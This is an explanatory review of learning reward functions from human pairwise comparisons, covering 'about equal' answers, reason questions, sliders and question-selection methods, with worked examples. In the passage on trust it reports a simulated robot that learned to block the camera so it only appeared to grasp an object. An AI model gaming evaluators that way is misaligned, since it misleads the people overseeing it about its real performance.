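# Equal answers and reasons in learning from human comparisons: what the experiments show

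## How a machine learns preferences from pairs of options

Learning from comparisons teaches a machine what a person wants. The machine shows the person two options, such as two ways for a car to change lanes or two replies to a question, and the person picks the better one. The machine uses these choices to work out a rule for scoring options, including options nobody has judged, then searches for behaviour that scores well. Engineers use the method to train robots and language models.

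In the simplest comparison, called a forced choice, the person must pick one of the two options. Researchers have tried adding an equal answer, which is a third reply such as "about equal", "tie" or "no preference". They have also tried adding a reason question, which asks the person to explain the choice after making it. The person answers by picking a feature, which is a measurable property of the options such as the car's speed, or by writing a few words. Either addition can take some of the person's time, so it is worth including only if it makes the learning faster, more accurate or more trustworthy.

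### Why not just write the goal down

People sometimes write a formula for the behavior they want, but this is harder than it looks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula for a good backflip, and the robot that followed it did flip, but not elegantly. The robot learned a better backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person answered in less than an hour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the technical account of the same work, adds that the researchers gave those answers themselves, so the result shows what people who know the method well can do with it.

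The other obvious way to teach a machine is to demonstrate the behaviour. But few people can move a robot arm with many joints gracefully, or safely perform an aggressive driving manoeuvre. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) gave both difficulties as reasons for turning to comparisons. Demonstrations can also mislead. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) points out that people seem to want a self-driving car to be more timid than they are at the wheel, so a car that copied its owner perfectly would be less timid than the owner wants.

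People can also score each option, for instance out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On their simulated robots, comparisons also worked better than scores when a program supplied the true scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size that the learner had trouble predicting them. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

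### From an answer to a belief

In the robot studies the options are trajectories, that is, recorded or simulated stretches of behaviour. The learner scores a trajectory by multiplying each feature by a weight, which is how much that feature counts, and adding up the results. With two features:

R = (weight on speed × speed) + (weight on distance × distance from other cars)

In a linear reward function, the designer picks the features beforehand and the learner only has to find the weights. Nobody can list in advance the features of a good reply, so for language models a neural network, called the reward model, produces the score instead.

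People do not always pick the option with the higher reward, so the learner also needs a rule for how they err. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

Only the difference in reward between the two options matters, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. The noise coefficient, β or beta, measures how reliable the answers are. When beta is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, the person comes to pick the better option almost every time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) still treats this old rule as the standard model in language-model training. Some researchers adjust it. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people occasionally slip however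 obvious the better option is.

Suppose the learner is trying to distinguish two kinds of passenger. A hurried passenger puts a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on distance, while a cautious one puts 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on distance. The learner starts by giving each kind a probability of 0.5 and assumes beta is 1. It shows the passenger trajectory A, with speed 3 and distance 1, and trajectory B, with speed 1 and distance 2, in arbitrary units.

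| Passenger | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 2.6 | 1.2 | 80% |
| Cautious | 1.4 | 1.8 | 40% |

The passenger picks A. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief, the learner multiplies each starting belief by the chance of the answer it got. That gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for hurried and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for cautious. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 67% and 33%. If the passenger had picked B, the results would have been 25% and 75%. A real learner does this for many candidate weightings and repeats it after every answer.

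### How little a forced choice carries

A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin flip. A forced choice has two possible answers, so it can carry at most one bit, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. It almost never carries a full bit, because the learner would have to consider both answers equally likely beforehand, and what the person wants would have to fully determine their answer.

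In the passenger example, the expected gain is much less than one bit. The learner starts with one bit of uncertainty and has 0.92 bits left after an answer of A, or 0.81 after B. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the expected drop is about an eighth of a bit. Much of the shortfall comes from noise, since even a cautious passenger picks A four times in ten. If beta were 5 instead of 1, the expected drop from the same question would be about 0.72 bits.

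Near-ties are far less informative. If B is almost identical to A, with speed 2.9 and distance 1.1, a hurried passenger picks A 51.5% of the time and a cautious one 48.5%. Either answer moves the learner's belief about which type of passenger it has from 50% to only 51.5%, and the expected gain is less than a thousandth of a bit. The person's choice is close to a coin flip, but it is recorded the same way as a firm preference.

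People can also split evenly between two options because the difference is hard to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent reply. Xing separates these comparisons from those where the options really are similar, whereas the Bradley-Terry rule treats both as small differences in reward. In Xing's model, attention serves as beta and varies from one pair to the next. When attention is low, halving it means each answer carries about a quarter as much information, and when it is zero, more answers do not help. Uneven attention can cause the second-best of three options to be ranked first, although a majority picks the better option in every pair.

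### What the two additions might contribute

An equal answer lets the person report that the difference is small. In the first pair, A is two units faster and B keeps one unit more distance. Someone for whom distance counts twice as much as speed would give A and B the same reward, so "about equal" would fit that person better than either passenger. An equal answer can therefore work almost like an equation between two weights, which a forced choice cannot. For the near-identical pair, both passengers would probably say "about equal", so the learner would avoid a random vote but learn little about either of them.

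In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues already let people mark two clips as equally good, and counted that answer as half a vote for each. People could also say they couldn't compare the clips, in which case the learner ignored the pair. Getting more information from an equal answer than half a vote each way requires a model of how small a difference must be before people stop reporting it.

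*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards equal answers on the ground that they cannot help to detect which of two language models people prefer. That seems right for this purpose, since a tie has no direction. The same argument does not apply to a learner that estimates weights, because it also has to learn how large the difference is. Discarding ties can also remove a lot of data. Xing analysed 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two language models, and 31% were ties.

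A reason instead identifies the feature that determined the choice. In the passenger example, "because it was faster" would add little to the choice itself, since speed is A's only advantage over B. But if A also gave a smoother ride, choosing A would not show whether speed or smoothness was decisive, and a reason could resolve this immediately. This ambiguity is normal because real options usually differ in several ways.

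Allowing "equal" answers and reasons raises the maximum information each comparison can provide. Three possible answers can carry up to 1.58 bits, and picking one feature out of four as the reason can add up to two more. Only experiments can show how close people come to these limits, particularly when they give reasons, which are only as reliable as their knowledge of why they chose.

### Choosing which pair to show

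Since most pairs provide so little information, a learner does better with active question selection, which means choosing which pairs to show instead of showing them at random. Two objectives are common. Volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced to this kind of learning in 2017, picks the pair whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the candidate weightings. In practice, this is a pair for which the learner considers both answers equally likely. Information gain is the expected drop, in bits, in the learner's uncertainty about the weights.

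Volume removal sounds similar to information gain, but Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in it in *Asking Easy Questions*. Their example is a household robot learning how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. To split the range in half, it asks whether the person would like 4.9 or 5.1, but no one can tell the difference. They also proved that showing the same trajectory twice gets the best possible score under volume removal and the worst possible under information gain.

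In the passenger example, volume removal prefers the near-identical pair to the informative one. For two options, its score is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the two answers. The near-identical pair scores 0.50, while the informative pair, where the learner expects A 60% of the time, scores 0.48. Under information gain, the informative pair scores nearly 200 times higher than the near-identical pair. The measures differ because information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer from the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner cannot predict but the person can easily give.

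Volume removal had worked tolerably before 2019, apparently because the computer's search tended to get stuck on decent pairs before it reached the highest-scoring pair, which was useless. In the 2019 simulations, the computer learned faster with information gain on all four tasks. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods with people, 15 on simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot, and the participants rated the information-gain questions as easier to answer.

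The same work includes a rule for when to stop asking questions. The rule assigns each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer. The learner should stop as soon as even its best remaining question has a penalty larger than its expected gain.

### What counts as better

Researchers can measure efficiency in at least three ways: per question, per answer or per minute. Each pair shown counts as one question, however much the person says about it, while a choice and the reason for it count as two answers. Counting per minute measures the person's time, which is usually what the researcher pays for. Which method looks more efficient can depend on the unit used. Christiano and colleagues, whose contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, found that longer video clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

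A 2026 experiment by Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, in *Beyond Labels*, shows how much this matters. The learner had to find out which words have positive connotations. Simulated annotators, built from real people's ratings, answered one of three kinds of question. The response times came from a separate test with people. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| What the annotator does | Seconds per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
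|---|---|---|---|
| Labels one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Picks one word of four and labels it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Ranks four words and marks the last positive one | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking does much better per question but slightly worse per minute. These figures are for words and labels, not pairs of trajectories, so they do not carry over to comparisons, but it still matters whether one counts questions or minutes. If a comparison takes four seconds and a reason takes another four, the reason has to add as much information as the choice did just to keep the amount of information per second the same.

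In a simulation, the researcher sets the true weights and can measure accuracy by comparing the learned weights with them. A real person's weights are unknown, so researchers can instead test whether the learned reward function predicts answers it was not trained on, or show people the behaviour it leads to and ask whether they like it. Good predictions are only limited evidence that the weights are right. If the faster car in every training pair also kept the greater distance, a learner could credit speed when the person cared about distance, and still predict well until a pair included a fast car that drove too close.

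Trust needs two measurements. Reported trust is how far people say they would rely on the system, typically on a questionnaire. Warranted trust is how far the system's actual performance justifies relying on it. An addition to the method could easily raise reported trust without changing warranted trust. For example, people might feel consulted when a machine asks for their reasons, even if the learner discards every one. Plain comparisons can also make a system appear to perform better than it does. In the 2017 work, OpenAI reported that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it.

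## The "about equal" answer in robot learning

With forced choices, the learner records a preference even when the person can't decide. Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016), in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, argued that the learner should record the indecision instead, because it contains information about what the person wants. They called their method CLAUS (Comparison Learning Algorithm for Uncertain Situations).

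### Treating indecision as a measurement

CLAUS learns costs instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better. When a person can't choose between the left and the right option, the learner concludes that the two costs are close:

|Cost(left) − Cost(right)| < ε

The threshold ε (epsilon) differs from person to person.

The learner starts without the costs or the threshold, so it keeps a list of hypotheses, each pairing one possible cost function with one possible threshold. On their poster, Holladay and colleagues draw four cost functions and three thresholds, which makes twelve hypotheses. The learner uses the threshold only to interpret the answers and does not try to find its exact value. It chooses questions with a method called equivalence class edge cutting, which draws a line between every two hypotheses that have different cost functions. Each answer makes some hypotheses less likely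 and weakens the lines attached to them. The learner asks the question that is expected to remove the most weight from the lines. Once the remaining hypotheses share a cost function, no lines are left to cut, even if the thresholds differ.

The method also allows for mistakes, which it assumes people make more often when the costs are close. It models the chance of an equal answer as a bell curve that peaks when the costs are identical and is wider for people with a larger threshold.

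### A test with a known right answer

Researchers can't check how a person really wants a robot to move, so Holladay and colleagues tested CLAUS by asking people which of two lines was longer, a question with a known answer. They hypothesized that the label on the third button would affect how well people did, and that offering the button would reduce the number of questions and be as accurate as forcing people to choose a line.

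The two candidate labels were "I am not sure", which describes the person, and "About Equal", which describes the lines. Someone who glances at the screen for half a second may be unsure about two lines of quite different lengths, and CLAUS would then wrongly treat the lengths as close. In their slides, Holladay and colleagues use "About Equal" for the final comparison with forced choice.

The study suggested that CLAUS needs fewer questions than methods that force a choice, with nearly the same accuracy. The abstract, poster and slides don't report how many questions it saved, how much accuracy it lost or how many people took part, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Line length is also an unusually simple case. Two lines of the same length are equal in the only respect that matters, but a person may be unable to choose between two robot motions because one is faster and the other is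 safer.

### A choice rule with a threshold

Bıyık and colleagues built the equal answer into the Bradley-Terry rule in 2019. Their version adds an indifference threshold, δ or delta:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(person picks B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

P(person answers "about equal") = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

A's reward has to exceed B's by delta for the person to pick A half of the time. The third line gives the equal answer the remaining probability, so the three probabilities add up to 1. If delta is zero, the equal answer has zero probability and the rule becomes the ordinary one with beta set to 1.

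Suppose delta is 1. If the two rewards are equal, the person answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 2, the person picks A 73% of the time, B 5% of the time and "about equal" 22% of the time. The threshold is therefore soft, and people sometimes pick an option when the rewards are equal or answer "about equal" when they differ.

Bıyık and colleagues took the rule from K. Krishnan's 1977 paper on consumer choice. Statisticians usually call it the Rao-Kupper model, after a 1967 paper, and researchers have since used it to train language models.

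### How much an equal answer is worth

Suppose the learner thinks that A may be better than B by 2, equal to B, or worse by 2, and considers the three cases equally likely. The expected information gain depends on delta:

| Threshold | Share of equal answers | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No equal answer (δ = 0) | 0% | 0.32 bits |
| δ = 1 | 30% | 0.39 bits |
| δ = 2 | 58% | 0.32 bits |
| δ = 3 | 78% | 0.19 bits |

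Each gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's average uncertainty. In the forced choice, the learner considers both answers equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The person's uncertainty is 1 bit if the options are equal and 0.53 bits in the other two cases, for an average of 0.68, so the gain is 0.32 bits. With a delta of 1, the gain is 1.58 − 1.19 = 0.39 bits, and with a delta of 3, it is 0.97 − 0.78 = 0.19 bits.

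A moderate threshold therefore improves the question by about a quarter, while a large one makes it worse than a forced choice. A person with a delta of 3 answers "about equal" 72% of the time even when one option is better by 2, so the learner gets the same answer nearly every time. Offering "about equal" to someone who overuses it can slow learning.

Most of the information comes from the answers that name a winner. With a delta of 1, they contribute 0.36 of the 0.39 bits. The equal answers contribute the other 0.03, because an equal answer raises the probability of a true tie only from 33% to 51%. After a forced choice of A, the learner gives a 59% probability to A being better by 2. This rises to 70% when the person chose A but could have answered "about equal". A learner that discarded every equal answer would still gain more information per question than with forced choices.

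This benefit depends partly on the formula. When A is better than B by 2, 12% of forced-choice answers are wrong. With an equal option and a delta of 1, only 6% of the answers that name a winner are wrong, because the equal answer replaces a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. In the CLAUS formula, it replaces the same share of both, so the odds between A and B within a pair don't change. Data from people are needed to tell which formula is closer to the truth.

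### Why identical options fooled the older method

Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its highest score to a question that compares two identical trajectories. The score is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers, so it is highest when all the answers are equally likely. With two answers, the maximum is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If both options are the same trajectory, people pick each one half of the time, whatever they want, so the question gets the maximum score even though the answer reveals nothing.

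Adding an "about equal" answer raises the highest possible score from 0.5 to 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.667. If delta is 1, an identical pair gets each preference 27% of the time and "about equal" 46% of the time, which scores 0.642. For the pair in the worked example, the split is 35%, 35% and 30%, which scores 0.665. Both pairs score 0.5 in a forced choice, but with the third answer the useful pair scores higher.

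The repair works only if the threshold, delta, is above about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Up to that value, people answer "about equal" to an identical pair at most a third of the time. No other pair gets the answer more often, so an identical pair is the closest to an even three-way split. With a delta of 0.5, it scores 0.655 and the useful pair 0.618. Bıyık and colleagues set delta to 1, which is large enough.

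### What the simulations showed

Bıyık and colleagues then tested the equal answer in four simulated environments: an abstract system described by six numbers, a car sharing a road with another car, a robot that tosses a capsule into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles. For each environment, they simulated 100 users with random weights. The learner chose its questions from 500,000 random pairs by either volume removal or information gain, with or without an equal answer. They measured alignment, which is how closely the direction of the learned weights matches that of the true weights, with 1 being an exact match.

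With the equal answer available, the learner consistently received fewer wrong answers, which favor the trajectory with the lower reward, and it found the weights faster. In the 2021 journal version, which combines the method with demonstrations, Bıyık and colleagues describe the improvement under volume removal as large. Information gain still did better than volume removal, with or without the equal answer. It also led to fewer equal answers, especially early on, because it avoids pairs that are hard to tell apart. Information gain and the equal answer partly solve the same problem, so the equal answer probably matters most when the learner chooses its questions badly.

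Some of the reduction in wrong answers is automatic, because an "about equal" answer can't count as wrong. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested whether the equal answers were informative by comparing a learner that used them with one that ignored them and removed those pairs from its list. Using them improved learning for the car, the tossing robot and the arm, and made very little difference in the abstract system. This supports modelling equal answers instead of discarding them.

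In practice, a learner isn't given anyone's threshold, so another test had the learner estimate it together with the weights. Each simulated user got a random threshold, delta, between 0 and 2, and the learner was given only the constraint that delta could not be negative. It did worse than a learner that was given delta, but still better than one that used forced choices. No simulated user had a threshold above 2, which is roughly where the equal answer starts to do harm in the worked example.

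These simulated users all answered by the same formula the learner used to interpret their answers. They never chose "about equal" out of boredom, or because one option was faster and the other safer. The simulations therefore show that an equal answer helps if people follow the formula, but not whether people do. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

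The 2019 paper included a proof that choosing the most informative question at each step comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. In the 2021 version, Bıyık and colleagues write that information gain has no such guarantee, so the support for it now comes from the experiments.

### The people in the study never had the option

In the 2019 studies with people, each participant answered 30 questions, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, in random order. Every question was a forced choice, so these studies provide no direct evidence about the equal answer.

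After each question, the participants also reported whether they could tell the difference between the two options. Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not tell apart, and information gain mostly avoided such pairs. The difference was statistically significant for the simulated car and tossing robot but not for the real robot arm. This suggests that people do meet pairs for which they would want a third, "about equal" button, but the learner treated their answers to those pairs as ordinary preferences.

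### From three answers to a slider

If a third answer helps, more answers might help further. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the buttons with a slider. The middle means no preference, either end means a strong preference, and the positions in between show how much better one option is. Three buttons, one of them for "about equal", amount to a slider with three positions. The researchers gave people a slider with 21 positions, which raises the maximum information per answer from 1.58 to 4.39 bits.

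The learner models the slider position as proportional to the difference in reward, until the difference is large enough that the person pushes the slider all the way. This threshold varies from person to person, so the learner estimates it along with the weights. Without noise, a position short of the ends would give an exact equation relating the weights. People are imprecise, so the learner treats the position as approximate.

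Wilde and colleagues first simulated a driving task with ten features. They compared the slider with a three-answer question, using three methods of choosing questions. One method, maximum regret, shows two trajectories that are each ideal for one plausible user and bad for another. The table gives the alignment after 20 questions.

| How the learner chose questions | Three answers | Slider |
|---|---|---|
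| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The slider was clearly better at finding the weights, but this had little effect on the car's behaviour. With information gain, the three-answer learner found trajectories worth 97% of the maximum reward, and the slider raised this to 100%.

The comparison may also overstate the slider's advantage. To simulate a three-answer question, Wilde and colleagues rounded the slider position to the nearest end or to the middle. A simulated user therefore answered "about equal" whenever the difference was less than half of that needed to push the slider all the way. For a quarter of the simulated users, this meant answering "about equal" for differences of up to half the largest possible. This threshold is very wide, and the worked example shows how overusing the equal answer loses information. Even so,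 forced choices did slightly worse than three answers in these simulations.

Wilde and colleagues then tested the slider with people, who took part online because of the pandemic. The participants taught a robot arm to serve a drink, including which drink to choose, how fast and high to move, and how to deal with a pan in its way. In the first experiment, 18 people answered random questions with the slider and with three buttons, and also answered slider questions chosen by information gain. In the second, 14 people used both formats with questions chosen by information gain. They answered ten questions in each condition.

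In both experiments, the weights learned from the slider better predicted the answers to ten further questions. Those questions also used the slider, which could favour it, although an appendix repeats the test on a mixture of both formats. The participants also watched the trajectory that was best according to the learned weights and rated how well it matched their preferences. These ratings did not differ significantly between the formats, though the three-button version scored slightly higher with random questions and the slider scored slightly higher with information gain.

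People found the three buttons slightly but consistently easier than the slider, and did not find the slider significantly more expressive. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the "about equal" button helps make the questions easy, and cite the 2019 paper for this. But the participants in that paper never had the button, so their ratings can't show that it makes the questions easier.

No one in the slider study made a forced choice either. Of the three studies, only CLAUS compared an equal answer with a forced choice in people, and its participants judged the lengths of lines.

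### How robot learning records indifference now

Recent work on robots often permits an equal answer but seldom models a threshold. A common method is still the half vote that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which codes a tie as 0.5, midway between the codes for the two options. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which turns live human ratings into comparisons, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use it. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), an AI model that looks at images supplies the same three labels in place of a person. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which also gets its labels from such a model, describes the equal answer as an option labellers may or may not have.

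A half vote teaches the learner something because it pulls the two rewards together, but it pulls equally hard no matter who gave the answer. Under a half vote, a tie counts as 1.5 times as likely if the rewards are the same than if they differ by 2. Under the threshold rule, that ratio is 2.1 for a person with a delta of 1 and 1.25 for a person with a delta of 3. The half vote therefore learns too little from a tie when the person rarely reports one, and too much when the person reports them often.

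Other researchers leave ties out when they fit the reward. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) taught robots new tasks using preferences people had given on related tasks, with 100 human labels for each earlier task. The system uses all three labels, including indifference, when it matches old pairs to new ones. But the formula that fits the reward has no term for ties, so pairs labeled indifferent have no effect at that step. Bıyık, who introduced the threshold rule to this line of work, is a co-author.

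People can also skip a pair. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) added a skip button because people struggled with the questions that were most informative in theory. It also mixed in more random questions to make hard ones less common. Each skip leaves the learner with one fewer answer, and in *CLARIFY* (2025), skipping made a standard reward learner perform worse on simulated robot tasks. *CLARIFY* instead selects pairs that are easier to tell apart. In *Comparing Comparisons* (2024), Feng, Jiang and colleagues show the person two pairs. The person picks the one that is easier to compare and answers only that one. This avoids many near-ties, and the choice also shows which of the two differences is larger.

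Much of this research uses simulated teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts its simulated mistakes from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark whose artificial teacher reports a tie when two trajectories have similar total rewards. An equal answer from this teacher means what the learner assumes it means, so these tests, like the 2019 simulations, can't show what happens when a person means something else by it.

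*DAPPER* (2025) is more informative on this point because it tested real people. Participants judged which of two robot behaviours was closer to a given target, and they could answer that the two were indistinguishable. For very similar pairs, they did so about 60% of the time. The share fell as the difference grew, and above a certain difference every participant could tell all the pairs apart, which fits a soft threshold. If the most similar pairs had practically the same reward, 60% would correspond to a delta of about 1.4, not far from the value of 1 that Bıyık and colleagues assumed. As with the lines, however, there was a single target and a right answer.

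When a task has several goals, "about equal" can also mean that the goals conflict. *SENIOR* (2025) gives the half-and-half label to pairs that it calls "incomparable", while other work gives the same label to pairs that are equally good. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), Drago, Mussi and colleagues argue that these are different answers. Two car trips can be equally fast and equally safe, or one can be faster and the other safer. In the second case, a person may reasonably refuse to choose. They propose four answers: A, B, indifferent and incomparable. In their model, "incomparable" becomes more likely the more the goals disagree, while "indifferent" is most likely when the options match on every goal.

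In the earlier passenger example, A was two units faster and B kept one unit more distance. If those units measure how much the passenger values each goal, one plausible setting of the model (γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0, where β is not the noise coefficient) gives "incomparable" a probability of 68% and "indifferent" 13%. A learner that offered a single "about equal" button would record both answers under the same label and infer that the passenger values the two trips equally. Separating the two answers makes learning harder, though. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more goals, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases can have a bowl-shaped error function, so the search for the best weights may settle on a wrong answer.

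## Asking which feature decided the choice: the 2018 driving study

A learner can infer from an equal answer roughly how large the difference between two options is, but not which features it comes from. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) tried to identify those features by asking, after each forced choice, which feature had decided it. They tested this on simulated users and then on ten people. The people mostly preferred the driving that a simulated car learned from choices and reasons to the driving it learned from choices alone.

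Researchers had asked people about features before. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) listed feature questions as one of three kinds a robot can ask, along with requests for labels and for demonstrations. Others had used feature questions to train classifiers. Basu and colleagues added a feature question to a comparison and learned a reward function from both answers.

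### What people saw and answered

Each question showed two trajectories of a car, seen from above, on a road with one other car. The person chose a trajectory and then picked the feature "most responsible for the difference in your preference". The list contained the seven features of the car's reward function:

- how close the car stays to the centre of its lane
- how far it keeps from the edge of the road
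- how well its heading lines up with the road
- its distance from other cars
- its speed
- whether it drives in the right-hand lane
- whether it reverses

With seven possible reasons, the follow-up can carry up to 2.8 bits, compared with one bit for the choice.

Basu and colleagues prepared 7,000 questions in advance, each a choice between two trajectories. Each trajectory was the best one under one of 19 reward functions in one of 40 traffic situations. They had already thrown out reward functions that encouraged the car to crash. Each choice was therefore between two styles of driving rather than two random movements.

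### How a reason changes the learner's belief

For the choice, the learner uses the Bradley-Terry rule. For the reason, it needs a rule for how people pick from the list. Basu and colleagues assume that each feature contributes its weight multiplied by the size of the difference between the two options on that feature. People then tend to name the feature that contributes most:

P(person names speed) = e^(β × contribution of speed) / (sum of e^(β × contribution) over all the features)

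This noise coefficient works like the one for choices, but it is a separate number.

The feature someone names may not be the one they care about most. Suppose a passenger gives speed a weight of 0.3 and distance a weight of 0.7, and one trajectory is four units faster than the other and keeps one unit more distance. Speed contributes 1.2 and distance only 0.7, so the passenger will probably say "speed". The learner can allow for this because it can calculate how much the two trajectories differ on each feature.

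A reason helps most when the choice is ambiguous. Suppose trajectory A is better than B by one unit on both speed and distance, and the learner is considering two kinds of passenger, each with 50% probability. The noise coefficient is 1 for choices and 2.5 for reasons.

| Passenger | Weight on speed | Weight on distance | Chance of choosing A | Chance of naming speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.9 | 0.1 | 73% | 88% |
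| Cautious | 0.1 | 0.9 | 73% | 12% |

Both passengers gain one unit of reward from A, so they are equally likely to choose it, and the choice leaves the odds at 50:50. The learner could repeat the question many times and learn nothing about the weights. If the passenger then says "speed", the odds move to 88:12. The expected information gain is zero bits for the choice and 0.47 bits for the reason.

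A different comparison could have been as informative as asking why. If A were one unit faster and B kept one unit more distance, the hurried passenger would prefer A by 0.8 and the cautious one would prefer B by 0.8. With a noise coefficient of 2.5 for choices as well, a choice of A would move the odds to the same 88:12. Asking why probably has two advantages over showing a better pair. The person has already watched both trajectories, and one answer can pick out one of seven features, whereas a choice can only separate the candidates into two groups.

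### Treating the choice and the reason as separate evidence

The learner combines the two answers by multiplying their probabilities. This assumes that the choice and the reason are independent given the reward. In other words, if a person's weights were known, their choice would not help predict their reason. Basu and colleagues call this assumption a design choice. It lets a person who picks the wrong trajectory still give useful information about which feature matters.

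The assumption can make the learner count the same evidence twice. In the earlier passenger example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, choosing the faster trajectory A over the more distant B raised the probability of the hurried passenger from 50% to 67%. If the passenger also gives "speed" as the reason, the formula raises it again, to 88%. But speed is A's only advantage, so anyone who preferred A would have to give that reason, whatever their weights, and the probability should stay at 67%.

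If the passenger chooses A and says "distance", the learner assigns a 93% probability to the passenger being cautious, even though A is worse on distance. In effect, it treats the reason as correct and the choice as a mistake. That may be right if the passenger clicked the wrong button, but it would be wrong if they misread the list.

Basu and colleagues mention an alternative rule that permits only reasons consistent with the choice, but did not test it. The two rules agree when every feature favours the same option, as in the 50:50 example. They differ when the options involve a trade-off, which is also when a forced choice is most useful on its own.

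### What the simulations showed

The simulations compared forced choices alone with forced choices followed by reasons, using 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions. In both formats, the learner chose its questions by volume removal, which gives its highest score to a pair of identical trajectories.

The first simulated users made no mistakes. With reasons, the learner did better on all four of Basu and colleagues' measures, but the effect was much larger on its confidence in the true weights than on the resulting driving. The reported statistics imply that the presence of reasons explained about a third of the remaining variation in the probability given to the true weights. The figure was about 4% for the total probability given to weights close to the true ones, and about 1% for regret, which is the reward the car loses by driving according to the learned weights instead of the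 true ones. It was under 1% for how closely the learner's single best guess matched the true weights.

Real people make mistakes, so Basu and colleagues ran a pilot with a few people to estimate their noise coefficients. They first estimated each person's true weights, then looked for the coefficients that best explained that person's answers. The estimate was 3.8 for reasons. For choices, it was 1.6 when people only chose and 5.65 when they also gave reasons, which surprised the researchers.

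They then simulated noisy users, with 100 runs for each set of true weights. Reasons again helped on all four measures. With so many runs, though, even a small difference is statistically significant. The researchers report only that each test statistic was above 335. A statistic of 335 would mean that the format explained about 0.3% of the variation.

Part of the improvement in this simulation could come from better choices. Basu and colleagues gave the simulated users the pilot's two choice coefficients, so those who gave reasons should also have chosen more reliably. (A caption lists the rounded values, 5 and 2, with the labels swapped, probably by mistake.) The simulation with perfect users avoids this problem because everyone in it chooses perfectly.

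Another test varied only the quality of the reasons. The simulated users always chose correctly, while the learner assumed a noise coefficient of 2.5 for reasons, whatever the true value. The learner did about as well as with choices alone when the reasons were almost random, and nearly as well as with perfect users when the reasons were nearly perfect. This suggests that bad reasons do little harm, but the test limited the harm they could do. If the learner treats every choice as correct, each choice rules out all the weights that would have led to the other option, and a misleading reason can only shift probability among those that remain. A misleading reason could do more harm when choices are noisy.

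Setting the coefficient at 2.5, below the pilot's 3.8, was probably wise, because a learner that assumes too high a value draws conclusions that are too strong. In the 50:50 example, the reason "speed" would move the odds to 95:5 if the learner assumed 3.8. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) later found that overestimating the coefficient is particularly harmful.

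### When people don't know the reason

People may be unable to say which of seven features decided a choice, so Basu and colleagues also simulated users who could answer "I don't know". The learner then used only the choice. The simulated users gave this answer whenever the formula assigned all seven features similar probabilities, between about 8% and 21% each.

The researchers expected results to improve when users could skip, because this would remove the least reliable reasons. They expected a second improvement from telling the learner when users would skip, because it could then avoid questions that would not get a reason. Only the first improvement appeared. The table shows the results after 40 questions.

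| Condition | Probability of the true weights | Probability of weights close to the true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Users must give a reason | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Users may skip | 0.016 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Users may skip, and the learner's model includes skipping | 0.003 | 0.23 |

The paper gives both 0.8 and 0.9 for the middle row. When its model included skipping, the learner did about as badly as if it had never asked for reasons. These figures are averages over 100 runs, but every run used the same true weights, so they may not hold for other users.

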